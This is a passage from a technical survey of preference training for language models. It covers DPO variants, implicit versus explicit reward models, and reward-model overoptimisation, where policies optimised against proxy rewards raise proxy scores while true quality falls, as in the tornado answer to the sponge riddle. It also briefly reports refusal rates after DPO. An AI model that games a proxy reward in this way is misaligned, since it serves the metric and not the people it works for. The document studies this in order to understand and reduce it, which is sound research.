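Kim and colleagues suggest that displacement may come from interference between pairs. When they trained on many pairs, the update for one pair also affected responses with related meanings in other pairs. Razin and colleagues prove that pairs for other prompts can add to displacement, but their one-prompt experiments show that displacement can also happen without such interference.

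Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization*, instead blame an imbalance in the loss. The loss is more sensitive to a response's probability when the response is rarer, so the rejected response increasingly dominates the gradient. But their analysis assumes that updates to different responses are almost independent, which rules out the similarity effect. Under that assumption, as with independent logits, training on one pair cannot make that pair's chosen response less likely.

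*On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) combines the two 2024 accounts. It studies group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that compares several sampled answers to the same prompt. According to its theorem, wrong answers can lower the probability of correct ones when the model gives the wrong answers a low probability, which resembles squeezing, or represents them much like the correct ones, which resembles CHES. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) had already found that correct answers often gain little probability under GRPO, or even lose some. Sampling from the current policy therefore doesn't remove the problem.

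Researchers have also asked whether it helps to stop the chosen response's probability from falling. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) compared 20 versions of DPO at 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. One, DPOP, penalises any fall in that probability below its starting value. It scored 53.6% against 49.8% for ordinary DPO, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, a supervised term largely prevented the fall, but the model still lost ability on some tasks.

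The results at 7 billion parameters are more favourable. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) tested a normalised form of DPO intended to reduce displacement and found that it improved OLMo-7B's benchmark scores and the quality of its generated text. The method scored about as well on benchmarks as DPOP and as DPO with a supervised term.

The CHES filter discards similar pairs, along with any information they contain about labellers' preferences. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) proposes keeping such pairs as comparison signals without applying a DPO-style loss to them directly.

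DPO doesn't generally make models refuse less, and Razin and colleagues don't claim that it does. *MCP Safety Training* (2025) used 4,410 pairs to teach several small models, including Llama 3.1 8B, to refuse requests that would misuse connected software tools. Most of the models refused more often afterward, although their refusals remained poor by the strictest measure. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) measured how often OLMo-32B declined culturally sensitive questions at different stages of training, and found that it refused more often after DPO than after supervised fine-tuning.

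## Implicit rewards and separate reward models on new kinds of data

When a policy moves beyond its preference data, the learned reward guides it on responses that nobody compared. An explicit reward model and DPO's implicit reward can rank those responses differently, even when trained on the same comparisons.

### Two rewards from one base model

Both rewards can start from the same language model. An explicit reward model feeds in the prompt and the whole response, takes the hidden state $h_{x,y}$ at the end and multiplies it by a scoring head, a single list of weights $u$. The implicit reward adds up log ratios of token probabilities along the response:

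$$r_{\mathrm{explicit}}(x,y)=u^\top h_{x,y},\qquad r_{\mathrm{implicit}}(x,y)=\beta\sum_k\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_k\mid x,y_{<k})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_k\mid x,y_{<k})}$$

Here $y_k$ is the $k$-th token and $y_{<k}$ is the text before it. Explicit and implicit reward models can be trained on the same pairs with the same Bradley-Terry loss. But two sentences with the same meaning and no words in common may have similar final hidden states, and so similar explicit rewards. Their implicit rewards depend on the probabilities of different tokens.

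### Accuracy on unfamiliar prompts and responses

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, compared implicit rewards with separate reward models in five settings. For three of these settings, they trained Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B on one preference dataset and tested them on five others. The training dataset was UltraFeedback in one setting, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data (HH) in another, and Arena, which contains human votes on chatbot conversations, in the third. The table shows these results averaged over the three models.

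| Training set | Same dataset: explicit | Same dataset: implicit | Other datasets: explicit | Other datasets: implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | 77.7% | 79.0% | 64.0% | 62.0% |
| HH | 71.6% | 72.3% | 66.8% | 63.1% |
| UltraFeedback | 80.5% | 78.8% | 67.9% | 65.4% |

On held-out pairs from the training dataset, neither reward had a consistent advantage. On the other datasets, the explicit reward won more than 90% of the comparisons.

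The remaining two settings used Gemma-2B and changed either the responses or the prompts. For new responses, Lin and colleagues kept UltraFeedback's prompts but had two versions of Llama 3 8B answer them. For new prompts, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles. The implicit reward was less accurate than the separate reward model in both. Across all five settings, it was 3 points less accurate on average and 7 points at worst.

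That gap is small compared with the accuracy both rewards lost on unfamiliar data. In the table, the explicit reward fell by about 10 points and the implicit one by 13. Harder test sets may explain part of the fall, but not all of it, because accuracy also fell on the same test set. The explicit version of Gemma-2B ranked 70% of HH pairs correctly after training on HH but only 58% after training on UltraFeedback.

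The implicit reward was also more accurate in some cases. After training on Arena, Gemma-2B's implicit reward was about a percentage point more accurate than its explicit reward on UltraFeedback. On the reasoning part of RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, the implicit reward scored 73.6% and the explicit reward 62.0%. After training on HH or UltraFeedback instead, the explicit reward scored higher on the reasoning part.

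### Why wording affects the implicit reward

*Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin et al., 2025) proves that an implicit reward model can tell correct responses from incorrect ones without becoming likely to generate the correct ones. This rules out the explanation that implicit reward models judge less well because they must also write correct answers, which is often harder than recognising them. An implicit reward can score every correct response at least δ above every incorrect one while the total probability of correct responses grows by a factor of at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$. If δ equals β and that probability starts at one in a million, it can stay below three in a million.

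They confirmed this with Pythia-1B on graphs of ten points, where the task was to recognise a route that visits every point once and returns to the start. The implicit reward identified the valid route in 99.3% of test pairs and the explicit reward in 98.0%, but the policy behind the implicit reward generated no valid routes.

Razin, Lin and colleagues also tested two smaller differences, using Llama 3.1 8B. Neither giving the scoring head the average of all the response's hidden states nor removing the reference from the implicit reward changed the pattern much. The reference may still matter somewhat. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) tested Pythia models on Reddit summaries and found that a token-by-token reward was less accurate than a scoring head on held-out pairs, and that including the reference lowered accuracy further.

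Their own explanation is that the implicit reward depends more on the particular tokens in a response. Suppose that training changes only the scoring head or the output embeddings and leaves the hidden states fixed. (The account of displacement from "No" to "Yes" made the opposite simplification.) One gradient step on a pair with chosen response $y_w$ and rejected response $y_l$ then changes the explicit reward of any other response $y$ in proportion to

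$$h_{x,y}^\top\,(h_{x,y_w}-h_{x,y_l})$$

If "sure" has a hidden state similar to that of "yes", and "never" has one similar to that of "no", training the model to prefer "yes" to "no" also teaches it to prefer "sure" to "never".

Training on "yes" and "no" does not help the implicit reward rank the second pair, "sure" and "never". Suppose the four words start with probabilities of 40% for "yes", 30% for "sure", 20% for "no" and 10% for "never". Raising the logit of "yes" by 1 and lowering that of "no" by 1 reduces "sure" to 19% and "never" to 6%. Both lose the same share of their probability, so their implicit rewards remain equal. Razin, Lin and colleagues prove that for one-token responses the implicit reward never exceeds 50% accuracy on unseen tokens, however long training lasts. The explicit reward can rank unseen tokens correctly if the hidden states are suitably arranged.

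In longer responses, the effect depends on which tokens the new response shares with the training pair. The new response's implicit reward tends to rise when it shares tokens with the chosen response in similar contexts. The reward can fall when the new response uses a different but equally plausible token in such a context, because raising the probability of the chosen response's token leaves less for the alternative.

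To test this, they trained four models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters to prefer agreement with a statement over disagreement. Each model saw only four wordings of agreement and four of disagreement. Both the explicit and implicit rewards ranked these wordings perfectly, including on new prompts. On new wordings, the explicit reward was still perfect, but the implicit reward was right only about 2% of the time.

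A score so far below 50% means that the implicit reward had learned something that made it favor the wrong responses. The wordings suggest that it had learned to penalize opening with "My". Half of the rejected training responses begin with "My judgement", so training lowers the probability of that opening. Both of the new agreeing responses begin with "My response", which counts against them in the test. This supports the claim that surface tokens matter, but it makes the 2% figure a poor guide to paraphrases in general.

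### Paraphrases, translations and new subjects

Razin, Lin and colleagues then trained six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs or on 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH, a set of correct and incorrect mathematical solutions. They used GPT-4.1 to paraphrase and translate the UltraFeedback test responses. The table shows average accuracy.

| Trained on | Tested on | Explicit | Implicit |
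|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | the same, paraphrased | 68.7% | 57.9% |
| UltraFeedback | the same, in French | 64.5% | 61.6% |
| UltraFeedback | the same, in Spanish | 66.2% | 61.2% |
| UltraFeedback | RewardMATH | 59.4% | 59.3% |
| UltraFeedback | RewardBench mathematics | 51.3% | 73.7% |
| UltraFeedback | RewardBench code | 75.4% | 83.0% |
| RewardMATH | RewardMATH | 97.1% | 97.2% |
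| RewardMATH | RewardBench mathematics | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | UltraFeedback | 48.7% | 47.5% |
| RewardMATH | RewardBench code | 60.4% | 74.0% |

The explicit reward was more accurate than the implicit reward on every reworded version of UltraFeedback, but it was already about 11 points ahead on the original wording. Paraphrasing lowered the accuracy of each by about 7 points, and translation lowered the explicit reward's accuracy more than the implicit reward's. Razin, Lin and colleagues argue that ordinary test responses are already a kind of rewording, since they resemble the training responses in meaning but use different tokens. That would explain the initial gap, but not why further rewording didn't widen it.

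The RewardMATH results are stronger evidence. The two rewards were equally accurate on held-out pairs from that dataset, but on another mathematics benchmark the explicit reward's accuracy stayed near 99% while the implicit reward's fell almost to chance.

When the subject changed, the implicit reward often did as well as the explicit reward or better. Its largest advantage was 22 points, on RewardBench mathematics after training on general chat, where the explicit reward scored close to chance. It also scored higher on code after both kinds of training. Razin, Lin and colleagues don't explain these results, which mean that sensitivity to tokens can't be the only difference between the two rewards.

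They also tested a reward model that takes the response and a question about whether it is correct as input, and uses the probability of "Yes" as the reward. Its results were similar to those of the scoring head. This suggests that the advantage on reworded text comes from processing the whole response before judging it, not from the scoring head itself.

### How much data each reward needs

Lin and colleagues found little difference between implicit rewards and separate reward models on familiar data, while Razin, Lin and colleagues found a large one after training on UltraFeedback, possibly because they used 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs and Lin and colleagues used about 100,000. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) trained both from a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model on 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons. The separate reward model's advantage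 appeared as the number of comparisons fell.

They attribute this to what the policy has to learn. To set the probability of its first token correctly, the policy must account for how good the possible continuations are and how likely the reference model is to generate them. A reward that depends on a few features of the finished response can therefore lead to a first-token preference that depends on many. An explicit reward model can avoid this complication because it scores finished responses.

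Shi and colleagues prove that, for two-token responses, an explicit reward model can have lower error than DPO when only $k$ of $d$ features matter. With $n$ comparisons, the explicit reward's squared error can shrink in proportion to $k\log d/n$, while DPO's can shrink no faster than $d/n$. If 50 of 1,000 features matter, DPO's error is about three times as large, ignoring constants. The result requires an estimator that searches for a reward with few features. The guarantee for their more practical estimator is too weak to establish an advantage over DPO in the range where DPO's lower bound applies.

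### Different policies from the same preferences

The optimal policy weights each response by $e^{r/\beta}$, so a disagreement between rewards about an unseen response can have a large effect. Suppose an explicit and an implicit reward agree on every compared response but differ by 0.5 on one that nobody compared. At β = 0.1, the two resulting policies will differ by a factor of about 150 in the odds of that response against a compared one.

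*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* tests this with unusually close controls. The policy and the explicit reward model started from the same fine-tuned Pythia model and were trained on the same comparisons of Reddit summaries. In the reward-model version, the policy generated 25 summaries per post, the reward model picked the best and worst, and DPO trained on these new pairs. The resulting policy beat ordinary DPO, with GPT-4o as the judge. A round of this training also improved a policy already trained with DPO, without any new human preferences.

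The procedure included new samples, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the reward. Lin and colleagues come closer. They started from one DPO-trained Gemma-2B model and used either its implicit reward or an explicit reward model to label newly sampled responses for further DPO. After two rounds, the win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval had risen from 10.1% to 13.9% with the explicit reward and to 11.1% with the implicit one.

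An explicit reward model doesn't always lead to the better policy. Shi and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, RLHF does at least as well as DPO when the reward model can express the true reward but the policy can't express the optimum, as in Gopalan and colleagues' example. When only the policy is flexible enough, DPO does at least as well as RLHF. Shi and colleagues produced both outcomes with GPT-2 by freezing parts of the policy or the reward model. They also suggest that a weak reward model helps explain why DPO beat PPO in one of the original DPO experiments.

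### Ranking accuracy and policy quality

Accuracy measures only whether a reward ranks two responses correctly. Reinforcement learning also needs the reward to differ clearly between responses the policy is likely to write. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure these differences by the variance of the reward over the policy's samples. They prove that the time needed to improve the policy by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to the variance raised to the power −1/3. If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, this minimum time is 10 times longer, even if every ranking is correct.

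In their main experiment, a large reward model stood in for human judgement. They made a copy that ranked every pair of responses the same way but gave them closer scores, and used it to train Pythia-2.8B. The policy improved much more slowly than it did with reward models that ranked only about two thirds of the policy's own responses correctly. After one epoch, improvement in the true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback pairs. The second correlation is negative partly because the copy was deliberately built to combine perfect accuracy with low variance. Accuracy still matters over longer training, because an inaccurate reward eventually leads the policy away from good responses.

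Explicit rewards also have an advantage by this measure. In the UltraFeedback experiment, their average gap between two test responses was 1.01 standard deviations, compared with 0.81 for implicit rewards. But the best reward model depends on the policy. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that benchmark accuracy strongly predicts how well a reward model selects the best of several responses, but that RLHF results also depend on whether the reward model and the policy come from the same model family. For DPO, the accuracy of the implicit reward is only weakly related to the policy's win rate.

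Explicit reward models can also fail badly on unfamiliar preferences. In Razin, Lin and colleagues' experiment, explicit reward models trained on mathematics ranked slightly fewer than half of the general chat pairs correctly. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested 24 reward models on requests that called for a particular style, such as a precise legal definition or a casual explanation for teenagers. Each request came with four responses, only one of which had the right style. The 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 reward model ranked 62.7% of pairs correctly, compared with 55.4% for the implicit reward of the Tulu 3 DPO model. The best model reached 70%, and none picked the right response out of four more than about 49% of the time.

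## Summarisation models that improve and then decline as they leave the reference

If a learned reward is less accurate on unfamiliar responses, a policy that keeps following it should improve at first and eventually get worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements of this effect. Their GPT-3 models are long out of date, but researchers still use their experimental design and fitted curve.

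### Gold and proxy rewards

Measuring quality at many distances from the reference would take a huge number of human ratings. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced human raters with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its score as the true quality of a response. They compared 100,000 pairs of responses and labelled the one with the higher gold score as preferred in each. They trained "proxy" reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these pairs, then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a proxy and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

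They optimised either by reinforcement learning with PPO or by best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Best-of-n does not change the model's weights. Its KL divergence from the reference is $\ln n-(n-1)/n$, which is 5.9 nats for n = 1,000 and 10 nats for n = 60,000.

With both methods, the gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. If $d$ is the square root of the KL, the gain in gold score over the reference followed

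$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\ln d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants that differ between methods and depend on the proxy. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the gold score up to n = 60,000.

One of their questions was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a 12-million-parameter proxy, the best of 10 answers was "A sponge". The best of 100 was about a tornado. It had a much higher proxy score than the sponge (0.90 against 0.23) but a lower gold score (−0.34 against 0.48). The best of 30,000 defined a pothole and had a higher gold score than the sponge, at 0.55. So the gold model makes mistakes too, and this kind of experiment can't detect them.

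Larger proxies led to higher peaks and slower declines. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Replacing the 1.2-billion-parameter policy with one of 6 billion barely changed the KL at which the gold score peaked.

Reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-n for the same gain, so Gao and colleagues warn against using KL to compare different methods. A policy can change in ways unrelated to the reward, which increases KL without making the responses better or worse.

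### The shape of the curve

The reinforcement learning curve has slope $a-b-b\ln d$, so it peaks at $d=\exp(a/b-1)$. The table uses $a=1$ and $b=0.4$, chosen only for illustration.

| KL from the reference (nats) | Gain over the reference |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 1.52 |
| 10 | 1.71 |
| 20 | 1.79 |
| 40 | 1.66 |
| 80 | 1.11 |
| 148 | 0 |

The gain peaks at a KL of about 20 and has disappeared by about 148. Beyond that, the policy is worse than the reference.

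Other positive values of $b$ stretch the curve without changing its basic shape. At $k$ times the best KL, the gain is always $\sqrt{k}\,(1-\tfrac12\ln k)$ times its maximum. The gain is therefore about 5% below its maximum at half the best KL and about 8% below it at twice the best KL. It falls to zero at $e^2$, or about 7.4, times the best KL, compared with 4 times for the best-of-n curve.

This also means that any fit with a positive $b$ predicts a decline somewhere, even if the measurements stop before reaching it. The formula can't be right very close to the reference either, because its slope there is infinite.

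### A KL penalty that worked like early stopping

Gao and colleagues set the KL penalty to zero in most of their PPO runs. When they varied it, a penalised policy reached a higher proxy score at a given KL, but not a higher gold score. The penalised runs followed the same gold curve as the unpenalised ones and stopped moving along it sooner, as if training had ended early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on the training settings. If it holds generally, the penalty coefficient β determines where on the curve a run ends but doesn't raise the peak.

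### Why quality falls instead of levelling off

Random errors in the proxy would not by themselves produce a decline. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. Responses that score 2 points above average on the proxy will then, on average, score 1 point above average on the gold score. Selecting harder still raises the gold score, but only half as much as it raises the proxy score.

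Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to responses unlike the proxy's training data, where the relationship the proxy learned no longer holds. For example, longer answers might always be better in the training data but stop being better beyond the lengths found there.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, studied how the amount of preference data limits the gain. They prove that, with $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$, the average gain can't exceed

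$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the true reward and $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. On this account, ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more nats of KL. The bound levels off as $K$ grows. A policy that used the best possible estimate of the reward would level off too, which again suggests that a decline requires a reward that is wrong in a systematic way.

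One study tested how the peak gold gain depends on the amount of data, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and Qwen3 proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. It trained no policies and instead selected or reweighted up to 8,192 sampled responses per prompt. As the data increased from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the peak gold gain grew roughly in line with $\sqrt{\ln M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation, but $\ln M$ explained 99.0%, so the exact form is uncertain.

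The theory behind the bound treats each response's reward as independent, so comparisons provide no information about responses that nobody compared. But all the test prompts were new, and the proxies must have generalised to them. The formula may fit the results well for reasons that the theory leaves out.

### DPO, IPO and SLiC on Reddit summaries

DPO has no separate proxy reward model for the policy to exploit. In a 2024 paper on scaling laws, Rafailov and colleagues tested whether the policy's quality still declines as it moves away from the reference. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters with DPO, IPO and SLiC, using seven values of β for each. They first fine-tuned each model, with supervision, to summarise Reddit posts, then ran one pass of preference training over about 92,000 pairs.

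The models summarised 256 held-out posts at the end of each run and at four earlier points, and GPT-4 Turbo compared these summaries with those in the dataset. For all three methods, win rates rose and then fell as KL increased. The 6.9-billion-parameter runs with the loosest constraints did best after a quarter of the data, or about 23,000 pairs. After that, their KL kept growing while their win rates fell.

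The 1-billion-parameter models moved much further from the reference at the same β, had low win rates and began to decline almost immediately. The largest models were less prone to decline. Gao and colleagues found that a larger reward model helped but that the size of the policy hardly mattered. These results need not conflict with theirs, because in DPO the policy also serves as the reward model.

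IPO generally stayed closer to the reference than DPO and SLiC and declined less. It showed little or no decline with the 6.9-billion-parameter model. IPO's fixed target margin is a likely reason.

Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning curve also fitted these results, with GPT-4 win rates in place of the gold score. Its error was about half that of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in $d$, which Gao and colleagues had used for best-of-n, fitted about as well. The data therefore support a rise and then a fall in win rate, but they don't establish how fast the decline becomes.

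Rafailov and colleagues also found improvement followed by decline when they trained Gemma 2 2B with DPO and SLiC on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, so the pattern isn't specific to Pythia or to summaries.

The usual training statistics did not predict where the peak was. Among models of the same size, loss and implicit reward accuracy were equally poor predictors of the win rate. To find the peak, developers have to generate responses and judge them.

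Rafailov and colleagues suggest that the decline may occur because the policy relies on estimated values for tokens it never saw in training. With a small β, even a slight overestimate can make such a token much more likely. The inflated value also carries back to earlier tokens, making the text that leads to the mistake look better than it is. They did not test this explanation directly.

### Win rates that rose as chosen summaries became less likely

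Likelihood displacement also accompanied the improvement in these runs. Rafailov and colleagues measured how far the log-probability of held-out chosen summaries had fallen below its starting value. Win rates rose as it fell, and declined only after it had fallen past a certain point. Stopping at the first sign of displacement would have produced a worse model.

Rafailov and colleagues conclude that some decrease in the likelihood of chosen responses is "even necessary for improvement". That is too strong as a general rule, since Tajwar and colleagues' Mistral-7B model improved while its chosen responses became more likely. It also overstates the evidence that displacement causes improvement. *From r to Q* explained that, in models fine-tuned this way, the size of the fall is roughly the KL with the two policies swapped, so plotting win rates against it mostly shows the same hump with a different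 measure of distance.

Still, the result is evidence that a fall in the chosen responses' probability isn't always harmful. It doesn't show which responses gained the lost probability, or whether they were better before the peak than after it.

### Extrapolating length

Length is an easy feature to extrapolate. Rafailov and colleagues cite earlier work by Park and colleagues, who found that DPO models kept writing longer responses after their win rates had stopped improving. To see how much length mattered in their own models, they sampled summaries of held-out posts from each policy and fitted

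$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}=\gamma\,|y|+\text{error}$$

where $|y|$ is the length of the summary. Length explained much more of the variation for the 1-billion-parameter model than for the larger ones. At every size, it explained more when the KL budget was small. Rafailov and colleagues' hypothesis is that a model with little capacity, or little room to move, relies on the simplest features of the data.

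Part of this relationship between length and log ratio arises because the log ratio is a sum over tokens. Each token in the policy's own samples adds a positive amount on average, so longer summaries tend to have higher totals. This may explain some of the result for the smallest model, which moved furthest from the reference. But this effect should be weakest when KL is small, and the measured relationship was strongest there, so the policies had probably also learned something about length itself.

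Even so, length poorly explains why win rates rose and then fell, because it mattered most at small KL and the fall came at large KL. Adding a length penalty to DPO changed the trade-off between KL and win rate for the 2.8-billion-parameter model, but the decline remained and may have become worse.

Penalising length can also hurt performance. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), a report on the 300-billion-parameter Ling model, found that plain DPO did better than a length-regularised version, particularly in mathematics and coding, where hard problems often need long answers.

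### Distance, training time and the judge

Within a single run, KL, the number of updates and the amount of data used increase together, so any of them could cause a decline over time. Comparing the final checkpoints is more informative because those models had all trained for one pass through the same data, and their win rates still rose and then fell as β varied. Repeated data can't be the cause either, because preference training used each pair only once.

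That comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of distance. A smaller β also keeps DPO training on pairs that the policy already ranks correctly, so it changes which examples have the most influence. A win rate measured on 256 posts also has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so small dips in an individual run mean little. The evidence comes from the pattern across all the runs.

The decline doesn't depend on using GPT-4 as the judge. This matters because a policy might drift towards a style that GPT-4 rates poorly without its summaries becoming less useful. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, used a gold reward model both to label the training pairs and to judge the results. They trained Llama-3.2-3B on the same summarisation task for two passes, with three random seeds. At β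 = 0.01, most of the existing methods they tested peaked after 30% to 40% of the data and then declined. The decline began before the models had trained on any pair twice.

### Changing the learning rate

Yamamoto and Kawahara come closer to separating the effect of distance from that of data. They first trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on text about 265 stories. It then answered 56.2% of multiple-choice questions about them correctly from memory. Next, they trained it for one pass through about 52,600 preference pairs, in separate runs at different learning rates, with β = 0.1. The table shows accuracy at each run's best checkpoint and at the end.

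| Method | Learning rate | Best | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 52.8% | 47.0% |
| DPO | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 56.0% | 54.6% |
| DPO | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 56.5% | 56.3% |
| IPO | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 55.7% | 46.0% |
| SamPO | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 57.3% | 57.3% |

All three DPO runs used the same data, but the late drop shrank from 5.8 points to 0.3 as the learning rate fell. This suggests that the main cause was how much the model changed, not the amount of data. However, the models hardly improved before the drop. About two thirds of the rejected answers were factually correct, so DPO was often making correct answers less likely.

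Yamamoto and Kawahara argue that total movement is proportional to the learning rate times the number of steps, which would make a lower learning rate interchangeable with stopping early. Their own results fit this only loosely. The best checkpoint at the highest learning rate came after a quarter of the data, so by this measure it had moved as far as the final checkpoint at the lowest rate. But its accuracy was 52.8%, compared with 56.3% for the checkpoint at the lowest rate. Larger steps may themselves do some harm, although the 3.5-point gap is only about twice the variation that Yamamoto and Kawahara found between random seeds for another method.

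IPO had the largest drop, the opposite of what Rafailov and colleagues found. The implementation is probably part of the reason. Yamamoto and Kawahara's version averages log-probabilities over the tokens in a response, so at β = 0.1 it trains towards a gap of 5 nats per token, or about 500 nats in total for two responses of 100 tokens. Without the averaging, the target would be 5 nats for the whole response.

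Formatting also broke down. By the end, only 55% of the IPO model's answers followed the required format, compared with 64% for DPO at the highest learning rate. Yamamoto and Kawahara think this accounts for part of the lost accuracy. But they scored only correctly formatted answers, so the bad formatting may be more a result of the damage than a cause of it.

SamPO, a version of DPO that computes the reward from equal numbers of tokens in the two responses, didn't drop, but its answers shrank to two words. That was enough for a multiple-choice test but would be useless for most other purposes.

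Yamamoto and Kawahara's own method had the opposite problem. It reverses the preference when the rejected answer is factually correct. Because rejected answers were longer than chosen ones in at least 98% of pairs, the reversed pairs favoured long answers. Accuracy reached 59.2% halfway through the data and fell to 58.0% by the end. Over the same period, the share of answers that ran to the length limit grew from 2.8% to 14%, and one answer repeated the same sentence 23 times. The overlong answers that followed the format were correct 44.5% of the time, compared with 60.0% for the rest.

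### Late declines in newer models

Some newer models have declined much more sharply than the Pythia models. *GroupDPO* (2026) tested a variant of DPO that learns from groups of eight responses, starting from a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model. Between checkpoints 200 and 1,139, its average score on six mathematics tests fell from 38.2% to zero. A score of zero on all six suggests that the model had stopped producing usable answers. With the same β and an added supervised term, the average fell less, from 50.6% at checkpoint 500 to 46.5% at checkpoint 1,139.

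The best stopping point also depends on the task. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on that family of open models, found that performance on different tasks peaked after different amounts of preference data and then fell. A single model meant for every task will therefore be trained too little for some and too much for others. The model that scores best after DPO is also not always the best one to keep training. Controlling response length during DPO lowered the Olmo models' benchmark scores at that stage, but led to a better model after reinforcement learning.

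## Penalising poorly covered responses

If a policy gets worse because it drifts towards responses whose learned reward is too high, one remedy is to make it less likely to produce them. Several algorithms do this through *pessimism*, which means treating a poorly covered response as worse than its estimated reward. This may also penalise some of the best responses, since they can be poorly covered too.

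### A small KL can hide a large ratio

The usual KL penalty, which HyPO also relies on, only weakly penalises poorly covered responses. Suppose a policy gives 5% of its probability to a response that the reference produces about four times in 100 billion, and otherwise follows the reference. This makes the response 1.3 billion times more likely, yet the KL is only 1 nat, because KL averages the logarithm of the probability ratio over the policy's samples. That logarithm is 21 for this response, which makes up only 5% of the samples.

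The χ² divergence depends on the square of the ratio instead:

$$D_{\chi^2}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\left(\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}-1\right)^2\right]$$

For the same policy it is about 32 million.

In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang and colleagues show why this is the more relevant measure. If a learned reward has mean squared error ε on samples from the reference, its average error on a policy's own samples is at most about

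$$\sqrt{C_\pi\,\varepsilon},\qquad C_\pi=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]=1+2D_{\chi^2}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Suppose the learned reward is 10 too high on the rare response and correct everywhere else. Its mean squared error on reference samples is about 4 × 10⁻⁹, which looks almost perfect. But the policy generates that response 5% of the time, so the average error on its own samples is 0.5. The bound gives the same figure, since $C_\pi$ is about 64 million.

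### χPO

Huang and colleagues build this penalty into DPO and call the result χ²-preference optimisation, or χPO. With a χ² penalty alone, the optimal policy can give some responses a probability of exactly zero, which breaks the formula that DPO uses to express the reward through the policy. They therefore penalise χ² and KL together, both with weight β. The optimal policy then satisfies

$$r(x,y)=\beta\,\phi\!\left(\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)+Z(x),\qquad \phi(z)=z+\log z$$

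As in DPO, $Z(x)$ cancels. The χPO loss is the DPO loss with φ in place of the logarithm and a limit on the size of the difference between the two implicit rewards.

When the ratio is well below 1, the logarithm dominates and χPO behaves much like DPO. Above 1, the linear term dominates. Making a response 1,000 times more likely than it is under the reference model raises its implicit reward by 6.9β in DPO but by about 1,006β in χPO. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and β is 0.1, the optimal χPO policy can make a response at most 11 times more likely, while the KL penalty alone allows a factor of up to about 22,000.

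The main theorem compares the trained policy $\hat\pi$ with any other policy π. With $n$ comparisons and a well-chosen β, the shortfall in true reward satisfies, up to a constant factor,

$$J(\pi)-J(\hat\pi)\;\lesssim\;V e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C_\pi\,\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here $J$ is the average true reward, $R$ is the largest possible reward, $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies under consideration, δ is the chance that the bound fails, and $V$ limits the gap between any two implicit rewards. The bound depends on the coverage of only the policy being compared. DPO's corresponding bounds depend on the worst-covered policy, however bad that policy is.

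A policy that always gives an answer the reference gives half the time has $C_\pi=2$, so χPO should need few comparisons to do about as well. If the reference gives the answer one time in a million, $C_\pi$ is a million, and the theorem requires 500,000 times as many comparisons for the same accuracy.

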